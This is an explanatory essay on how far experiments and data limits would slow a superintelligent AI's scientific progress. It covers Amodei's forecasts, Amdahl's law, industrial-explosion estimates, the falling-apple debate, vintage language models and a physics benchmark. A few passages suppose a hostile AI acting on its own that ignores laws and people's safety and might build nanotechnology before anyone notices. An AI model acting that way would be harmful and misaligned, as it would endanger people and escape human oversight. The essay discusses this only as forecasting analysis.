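Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he attacks a scenario very close to Yudkowsky's, in which a new superhuman AI orders proteins by post and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly says "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

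His first reason is the lack of data. He thinks no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His second reason is that many experiments take a fixed amount of time, however fast an AI thinks. Cells grow at their own pace, and a study of ageing has to wait for its subjects to age.

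Kelly overstates the first point. Astronomers' old records of Mercury's orbit supported a radically new theory once Einstein had thought of it, so smarter physicists might well find something new in old collider data. Kelly's second point is strong for medicine but weaker for molecular machines, because a part that moves billions of times a second doesn't need years of observation. Most of the delay would come from making the part and the instruments to examine it.

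A reader of the essay objects that scientists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed computer models of real things, and that experimenting on a model is a kind of thinking. Kelly had already partly answered this by writing that people can speed up a simulation but still have to check it against the real thing, which runs at its own speed.

Kelly ends by telling readers they can relax, but his argument doesn't justify that much comfort. He expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, and a lot could happen in the first two years even if little happens on the first day.

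In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software. That took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could only expand testing cautiously.

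They expect similar delays elsewhere. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn each line of business, or even each company, separately. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and they think societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up those experiments quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, adds that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

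Much of this concerns businesses that want to use AI legally and safely. When Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in May 2026, they noted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of an AI acting on its own, which wouldn't need customers or regulatory approval and might not care if its tests hurt someone. It would still have to learn things that nobody has recorded, and dangerous tests might attract attention.

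Narayanan also says, in his conversation with Cotra, that skills carrying over from games to much more open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. Cotra worries that AI companies could use simulated training and work inside their own offices, and almost nothing else, to build an AI that can learn a new task in the outside world from very few examples. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

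## The view that experiments stay necessary but get fewer and faster

Most people who put numbers on these forecasts assume that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, and they try to estimate how long those would take.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the best-known estimate of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These AIs have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

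### What would hold back a country of geniuses

Amodei thinks more intelligence can be of little use when something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests five things that might run short or get in the way.

Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they know what the next one should be. Sometimes the data don't exist, and Amodei, like Kelly, gives particle physics as the example. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, starting from measurements a million times more accurate extends it by only six days. Laws, habits and the need to avoid hurting people slow many projects. The laws of physics rule out others. A hostile AI might ignore the law and people's safety, but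 the other four limits would still apply.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator. It would therefore wait a lot at first and less later.

He bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on how biology advances. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many of the projects were small and cheap. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could work on them at the same time.

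Amodei adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because biologists only showed in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and they needed several more years of laboratory work to find out how it cuts DNA. A cleverer scientist in 1990 might have guessed what CRISPR was for, but would still have had to do much of that work.

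He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because biologists could fit a century of progress into a single year only if almost nothing had to be redone. Studies on animals and newly designed, costly equipment would all have to work on the first attempt. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average.

These two opinions are compatible if each experiment has a fixed delay but an AI can run many at once. Suppose a new treatment needs five successive rounds of testing, and each round lasts four months. Nobody could finish the testing in a year, however clever they were. In ten years, an AI could finish testing thousands of such treatments in parallel if it had enough laboratories.

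Amodei expects AI to get around many of these bottlenecks eventually, but he claims it would take years, and his evidence for the number of years is mostly his own experience as a biologist. A reader in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that a far smarter AI would find no way around them, which is not quite what Amodei claims. MIT FutureTech still quoted his estimate in March 2026, in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* The group agreed with him about the direction of change but was "cautiously ambivalent" about its size.

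### A formula for the delay

Suppose people would need ten years for a project, and would spend eight of those years thinking and two experimenting. Call the thinking share *a* (here 0.8) and the experimenting share *b* (here 0.2). If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people and gets through the experiments *e* times as fast, the thinking takes *a*/*s* of the original time and the experiments take *b*/*e*. The speed-up of the whole project is the old time divided by the new time:

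S = 1 / (a/s + b/e)

If the AI thinks 1,000 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, S = 1/(0.0008 + 0.2), which is about 5. The eight years of thinking shrink to three days, and the project still takes two years. If the experiments also go ten times as fast, S = 1/(0.0008 + 0.02), or about 48, and the project takes eleven weeks.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a shopper whose faster car doesn't shorten the hour spent in the shop.

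Beyond a certain point, faster thinking saves little time. An AI that thought a million times as fast as people would finish the ten-year project less than three days sooner than one that thought a thousand times as fast. Even with instant thinking, S can't exceed *e*/*b*, so predicting a speed-up of S implies that experiments will go at least S × *b* times as fast.

"Faster" here includes needing fewer experiments. An AI that needs a fifth as many experiments and does each one in half the time has *e* = 10. Running experiments in parallel also raises *e*, unless each one depends on the result of the last.

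### Why the shares are not fixed

Some rough figures for *b* now exist. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If an AI did everything else instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 2.5.

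The study's own model gives a larger gain of three to four times for these fields, and 15 to 16 times for the most computational ones. It measures scientific output on a fixed budget rather than the speed of one project. The gain is probably larger because the model, unlike the formula, lets researchers rearrange their work around whatever is still scarce. Both figures are calculated for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Even if every scientist used today's AI, the model gives a gain of only about 1.4 times in chemistry and about two times in computing.

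The 40 percent is also a figure for human work, and thinking takes people a lot of time. A chemist who could settle a question with one day in the laboratory or six months of calculation will go to the laboratory. An AI that could do the calculation in an hour would calculate instead. It could also use the six substitutes that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as looking for the answer in old data. If it avoided nine out of ten experiments in these ways, the ten-year project would take eleven weeks, even with each remaining experiment running at its normal speed.

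Some of the work in an experiment is administrative. Clinical trials, for example, often take a long time to recruit enough patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software could shorten this step by searching medical records for people who qualify. The trial would finish sooner, though the drug would take just as long to act.

But the share of research time spent on experiments could also be higher than today's figures suggest, because scientists tend to choose problems they have the equipment to study. Someone developing molecular machines would first have to build much of the equipment, and might then spend most of the time finding out why the parts stick together. If experiments took up half the time needed to develop a new technology, and went no faster, even an infinitely fast thinker could only double the speed of development.

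### What happens when only the thinking gets faster

Scientists who use AI already have a mild version of this problem. In the survey that Hall describes, 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). In a 40-hour week, that would speed up their work by about a fifth if they spent all the saved time on the same projects.

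About 25 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had shrunk, while 41 percent said it had grown. The formula predicts a growing backlog when *s* rises and *e* doesn't.

A longer list of hypotheses can help if someone can tell which are best. A scientist with 50 could then test only the top five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without a good reason to think it will produce a useful result. If a future AI could rank its own ideas much more reliably, it would need fewer experiments for each success.

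Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, so AI has sped up even the thinking part of research unevenly. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

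None of these people had AI as capable as the AI Amodei describes. He expects it to plan experiments, run laboratory robots and invent better instruments, while today's scientists mostly use AI for desk work. The surveys are good evidence about the effect of speeding up desk work alone, but weak evidence about how much a far better AI could speed up laboratory work.

### How forecasters treat trial and error

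Some forecasters focus on technology that already works. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, ask how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work. They expect three stages, in which AIs first direct human workers, then run factories where robots build more robots, and finally develop nanotechnology. They call the essay a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

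In the first stage, *The industrial explosion* predicts about ten times today's physical output. Davidson and Hadshar get this figure by multiplying three guesses: each worker becomes twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is 12, which they round to 10. In the second stage, they expect the number of robots to double about once a year with current physical technology.

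Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist, reaches a similar figure in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steelworks, power stations and machines. If labour is free, and $100 of equipment can produce another $100 of equipment in a year after replacing whatever wears out, the economy doubles in a year.

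An economy that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. But both figures describe only how fast an AI could copy equipment that people already know how to build, because input-output tables don't include machines that nobody has invented.

Trial and error comes earlier, when someone has to develop robots that can do all this work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes the same kind of calculation and assumes that building the machinery is relatively straightforward. The two decades that developers spent on self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that. If general-purpose robots took ten years of testing, the doublings would start ten years later but be just as fast.

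The order of the stages also affects whether people would get a warning. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, nanotechnology comes after the spread of robot factories, which nobody could miss. An AI that could design nanotechnology with very few experiments wouldn't have to wait for the factories.

Growth might also become much faster later. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Part of the argument for very fast growth is that fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI accepts that the flies prove physical things can multiply that fast, but considers them weak evidence about what an AI could build. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce a fruit fly.

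Other forecasters focus on how soon AI will be able to do the thinking. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a widely read scenario in which AIs become superintelligent within a few years. In 2026 the group reported that AI was getting better at programming faster than the group had expected. One of its forecasters had assumed that before an AI could fully automate programming, it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at programming tasks that take a person three years. He lowered that requirement to tasks that take one year.

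This change affects when *s* becomes very large, but not *e*. The 2025 scenario has AIs direct a rapid build-up of robot factories, and compares this with the conversion of car factories during the Second World War. If the factories took much longer to build, the AIs would depend on people for much longer, even if the programming forecast was exactly right.

Economic models leave out individual inventions almost entirely. Epoch AI writes that a measure like GDP can be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, and this applies to its own 2025 model, GATE, which gives no date for nanotechnology. GATE divides the economy into tasks and lets AI take over more of them as computing power grows. Its closest equivalent to the experimenting share is a setting for how easily plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If this is set very low, a few tasks that AI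 can't do, which might include laboratory work, hold back everything else. If it is set fairly high, growth takes off much sooner.

Cotra gives a timeframe of a year or two after superhuman AIs start work on inventions, and she expects them to develop more powerful successors during that time. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research. It is less convinced that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology.

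*The future will be weirder than that*, a forum post, is a little more cautious. It supposes that people would develop molecular nanotechnology within 500 years, and that a superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could do it in "five years or so". This estimate is 500 divided by 100, so it assumes that experiments speed up as much as thinking does. If experiments take up 100 of the 500 years and go no faster, the AI needs 104 years. If they go ten times as fast, it needs 14.

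The rule that experiments must go at least S × *b* times as fast lets readers compare such forecasts, even when the forecaster doesn't mention experiments. The table assumes that thinking takes no time.

| Forecast | Overall speed-up | Required speed-up of experiments if they take 20% of the work | If they take 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a century of biology in ten years | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cotra: nanotechnology in two years, if people would need a century | 50 | 10 | 20 |
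| *The future will be weirder than that*: 500 years of progress in five | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 500 years of progress in five weeks | 5,200 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |

Cotra doesn't say how long people would take, so the century in her row is only an illustration. The last row shows the faster of the two possibilities that a commenter raised under *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*.

Amodei's forecast requires only a modest speed-up. An AI could plausibly get through its experiments two to four times as fast by choosing them well and running several at once. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, so the first row applies to it too. Getting through experiments 20 times as fast would probably take new instruments and far more laboratories as well. A thousandfold speed-up is hard to imagine unless the AI hardly needed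 experiments at all, and in that case the middle view would be the same as Yudkowsky's.

### Estimating one technology at a time

A single figure for "experiments" hides large differences between technologies. Epoch AI points out that an axe and a nuclear weapon are both inventions, but the nuclear weapon is much harder to develop. In a July 2026 essay, it proposes three steps to correct forecasters' neglect of such differences.

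The forecaster should first pick one technology and define it concretely. One of the essay's examples is a space probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards. The forecaster then states assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers exist, how fast they think and what machines they can control. Next, the forecaster estimates how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions shows which ones matter.

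Epoch AI knows of only one person who has done this publicly. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that the energy supply could double in a matter of weeks. Solar power is an easier case than nanotechnology because engineers have decades of measurements of how solar panels perform. A similar study of molecular machines would need an estimate of how many prototypes are likely to fail, and nobody has built enough of these machines to know.

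The proposal builds on an older practice called exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out how people could eventually build something. The essay cites two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before such satellites were in use.

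Tsiolkovsky's equation says that the speed a rocket gains equals the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight. A rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen has to weigh roughly eight times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit. With gunpowder, whose exhaust is much slower, the ratio would have to be in the thousands. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder without building anything. But he couldn't calculate how to stop an engine from exploding, and other people spent much of the next 41 years learning how to do it.

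Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. We can't tell from two successes how often such calculations turn out right. Both successes also involved showing that a design was possible, not predicting how long people would need to make it work.

Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, forecasters can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least learn which extra abilities a superintelligence would need.

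For a technology with no track record, the number of rounds of testing may be easier to estimate than the share of time that experiments take. If each round depends on the last, the total delay is at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Twenty rounds take 20 months if each lasts one month, which would fit Cotra's forecast, but ten years if each lasts six months. To choose between these figures, a forecaster has to know how much an AI could find out before the first round and how quickly somebody could build and test each new version.

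## How much can be learned from data already in hand

How close an AI's first prototype comes to working depends partly on how much the AI can learn beforehand from existing data. Yudkowsky's boldest claim about this concerns a video of a falling apple.

*That Alien Message* imagines a superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam and gives every hypothesis its proper probability. By the third frame, according to the essay, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though Newton's older theory might still be ahead. The essay adds that the AI might guess general relativity from a single frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

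### Three frames of an apple

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the claim by asking what the pictures would show.

One frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the next frame, marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge. Some marks vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. The AI could work out from this that it is looking at a solid object in three-dimensional space.

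The third frame reveals acceleration. If the apple's heights in three successive frames are h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the time between frames is Δt, the acceleration is

a = (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃) / Δt²

At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, which a webcam can easily pick up. But three heights give only one value for the acceleration, so the AI would need a fourth frame to check whether it is constant. The AI doesn't know the size of the apple or the time between frames, so it would have to measure the acceleration in pixels per frame per frame. After that, each extra frame soon adds much less, and titotal points out that frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

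In Newton's theory, every object attracts every other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If two 100-gram apples fall side by side, half a metre apart, this attraction moves each one only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A video of them therefore looks like evidence against the theory, because they don't appear to move towards each other. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force as the other apple's gravity. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very delicate balance and a sealed enclosure to keep out draughts.

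The AI could explain the fall more simply than Newton did, by supposing that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that things speed up downwards unless something stops them. To arrive at Newton's explanation, it would have to suppose that an object outside the picture has more than 10²⁵ times the apple's mass and a centre thousands of kilometres away. It couldn't check that gravity weakens with distance, because the strength of gravity changes by only three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because near the Earth's surface it changes Newton's predictions by only about one part in a billion. Over three frames, the apple's positions under the two theories differ by less than an atom's width.

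However, one of titotal's rival explanations, that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship and the floor is rising to meet the apple, helps Yudkowsky's case. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that someone inside such a ship could not distinguish the acceleration from gravity. An AI that considered the spaceship would have one of the theory's main ideas, but no evidence for the rest of it.

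### Replies to the test

titotal sets a harder test than Yudkowsky's wording requires. titotal asks whether the AI would rate Newton's law as very likely after three frames, and give general relativity a decent chance after one frame and some grass. Yudkowsky asked only for general relativity to be under consideration. titotal accepts that people can read the passage that way, but answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations, and that what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned.

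On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky is probably right, but the frames of the apple contribute little. Mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. An AI that had explored enough mathematics could have listed theories of curved space-time, along with countless wrong theories, before it saw any frames.

Defenders of the claim also object that titotal's pictures are too bare. Real footage has background objects and shading, which shows where the light comes from. Those details would help the AI work out the layout of the scene and perhaps something about light. But an ordinary camera records only three colour values at each point, too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and background detail doesn't make a movement smaller than an atom visible.

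A more technical reply is that the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's essay favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express, and the shortest program that reproduces the video may not use the real laws of physics. One uncompressed frame from a basic webcam takes up nearly a megabyte, which seems like plenty of information to identify the known laws, since they might fit into a kilobyte, but most of that megabyte describes the apple's skin and the lighting. A program that used the real laws would also have to specify the planet, the camera and the apple, which would take far more space than the laws do. A program that just drew a red ball moving down the screen faster and faster could be much shorter.

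titotal's own pictures came from software of that kind. The apple is from a computer-animated video and the grass from a 3D graphics project, and neither program contained Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

### When two theories fit equally well

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. If two theories predict the same data equally well, nobody can use those data to choose between them. Bayes' rule shows why greater intelligence doesn't help. For theories A and B and data D,

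P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data. The first square bracket compares how well the two theories predicted the data, and the second is the odds before seeing it. If both theories predicted the data equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. An AI may still prefer the simpler theory, but it would have preferred that theory without the data.

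When several theories fit the existing data, a designer often doesn't need to know which one is right. Someone building a footbridge can use Newton's theory or Einstein's, because the answers differ by far less than the thickness of the paint. The difference does matter for GPS clocks. So a designer needs to check whether the theories' predictions differ enough to affect the new machine.

Suppose two models of how molecules attract each other both match every published measurement but differ on whether a new molecular bearing would turn freely or stick. An AI could search for a forgotten measurement that distinguishes the models, try to calculate the answer from more basic laws, or design a bearing that works either way. If none of these succeeds, somebody has to test the bearing.

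### What Einstein had to go on

Yudkowsky cites Einstein as someone who got a long way with little data and still wasted most of it. titotal instead cites the centuries of precise astronomy behind Einstein's theory. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts the history in some detail, and that history gives each of them some support.

Einstein already had special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time for observers moving at constant speed. It agreed with the known equations of electricity and magnetism, and with experiments that had detected no change in the speed of light as the Earth moves.

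Einstein also knew that an object's inertial mass, which is how hard it is to accelerate, equals its gravitational mass, which is how strongly gravity pulls on it. In Newton's theory this equality is a coincidence. Newton confirmed it with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to one part in a billion.

The other clue was Mercury's orbit. Its closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had attributed the extra shift to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

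The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was not enough to single out Einstein's theory, because by 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory that also accounted for it. But Nordström's theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift in the wrong direction and that gravity would not bend light.

Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea to the final equations of general relativity. In 1907 he realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two more years on a wrong theory. One reason he abandoned it was that it didn't fit old measurements of Mercury's orbit. In November 1915 he found that his new equations did fit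 them.

British astronomers used the 1919 eclipse to test a different prediction, that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. They photographed the eclipse from Brazil and the island of Príncipe, and their best photographs gave results close to Einstein's figure. The observations checked a prediction that nobody had adjusted to fit known results, but they played no part in inventing the theory.

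The prediction could easily have been wrong. In 1911 Einstein had calculated only half the correct bending, because he hadn't yet realised that gravity also curves space. A German expedition set out to test the lower figure in 1914, but war broke out before it could. Einstein's main idea was right in 1911, but a device that depended on his number would probably have failed.

Einstein's success is therefore better evidence that theories can be worked out from existing data than that machines can. A theory of gravity consists of a few equations that apply to all objects, while a machine also depends on many particular facts about its materials and parts, which the equations don't include. But Einstein could discard a faulty theory and lose only the time he had spent on it. An AI could discard faulty designs in the same way, but only if an old measurement exposed the fault, as Mercury's orbit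 did for Einstein.

### Models that have read only old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. Several teams have since built "vintage" models from old text, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Nature*.

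The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then, Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration. A model trained on those papers would mostly have to find the right mathematics. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do that if given Einstein's assumptions.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something harder with a far weaker model, Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and learned only from texts written before 1900, about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the web page for one version of the model, describes how Hla trained it further on physics texts and then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain.

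Hla's prompts described discoveries such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Another prompt gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a version of the accelerating spaceship. On the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy. Most of its other answers failed. 张 reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

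The version described on the web page scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version did better. Such scores are hard to interpret because the prompts contain large hints. Someone who knew the history of physics chose the observations that turned out to matter, whereas Einstein had to find out for himself which puzzles were worth years of work. The lift in the prompts also reveals the main idea of general relativity.

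The failures are also weak evidence that old data contain too little information, because a physicist with no more ability than Hla's model would not have discovered relativity from any amount of data. Hla's model learned from little text by recent standards. Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many.

A larger vintage model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*). It can't be used to test whether a model could rediscover relativity, because people were already writing about relativity before 1931. Its developers hope to learn whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have shown it a few examples of computer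 programs, which didn't exist in 1930, and asked it to write new ones. It sometimes succeeds with one-line programs. It once turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Old text is also difficult to work with. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Some newer text got through their filters, so talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The developers also used modern Claude models to train it in conversation, and this training may have passed on modern habits. Vintage models therefore look less able than they could be because clean text is scarce, but any modern material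 that leaks into their training makes them look more able.

The best match for Hassabis's test so far may be TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the model's prediction error, measured in bits per character, is about 30 percent higher on text from after its cutoff than on earlier text. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a case of a vintage model rediscovering general relativity. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than today's leading models.

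Researchers can't solve this problem by disguising the physics they give a modern model. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two explanations was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time with the usual names and 48 percent after the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. But even with the names replaced, it got every answer on relativity right because it recognised the formula.

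*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer version, in which a committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough that the AI had not seen and supply all the relevant knowledge from before it and none from after. This should make it harder to tailor the prompts to the answer, but someone would still have to collect enough clean text.

### Whether language models can invent theories

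Zahavy doubts that better data would be enough. He thinks language models are good at induction (finding patterns in many examples) and rapidly improving at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but "structurally incapable" of abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). In his account, Einstein got his starting assumptions through abduction.

One of his reasons is that Newton's theory had almost no errors left to correct. An AI that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to replace the theory, and might have proposed an unseen planet like Vulcan instead. The other is that Einstein imagined what falling would feel like, while a language model has only text. Zahavy suggests letting AIs act in simulated worlds, where they could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

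A study by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues supports part of this. They trained an AI on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The AI learned something about the orbits but, as 张 describes it, came up with a different wrong law for each planetary system. The orbits held enough information to find the right law, so the AI's errors were not due to a lack of data.

Other researchers dispute Zahavy's explanation. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, mention critics who point to routes to general relativity that don't depend on bodily experience, and suspect instead that an AI needs to face some physical consequence for being wrong. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) found that several models can abandon their usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, which is a small part of what Einstein did. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026)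 calls the limit "debated" because Google's Co-Scientist system has proposed hypotheses whose predictions held up in the laboratory.

"Structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw from one physicist's history, and it applies to language models rather than to every possible AI. The limitation may also matter less for designing machines than for discovering new physics. Physicists have known the laws that govern ordinary molecules since the 1920s, so someone designing a molecular machine has to apply those laws correctly to something new, not replace them. AI has recently become very good at a related task.

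### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers nobody had published. The problems came from specialists in many fields, including fluid flow, particle physics and black holes. A leading expert on the topic could typically solve one in a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run programs. The whole set cost about $116 in computing.

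One problem started from a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional space-time. Each AI had to find the method, adapt it to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. The same work took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AIs used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Astra still solved 46 problems without web access. Many of these depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a capable AI could draw much more from existing research than any human can.

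It can also find mistakes in that research. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the specialists checked, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now asks Astra to check one of his old papers every day and says it finds something to comment on in almost all of them (unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026)).

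The exact score is somewhat uncertain because each system took the full test only once. Some specialists had also used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may not have been entirely secret. But a few lucky answers or leaks would hardly change the overall result. In September the best models had solved about 60 percent of an early version. Suvrat Raju, who started the project, says he won't write another set because the contributors have already supplied the hardest problems they could.

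The test doesn't cover what Zahavy says is missing. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone extends a known result with known techniques. Nobody asked the AIs to choose an important question or invent a theory. The researchers also find that today's AIs have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to an easier related problem when the original is too hard.

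Astra failed only one problem, which no other system solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce the curve shown. This requires working backwards from data to a law, as Yudkowsky's AI must do with the apple. A single problem is weak evidence, especially since the intended answer relied on a slightly loose reading of the question.

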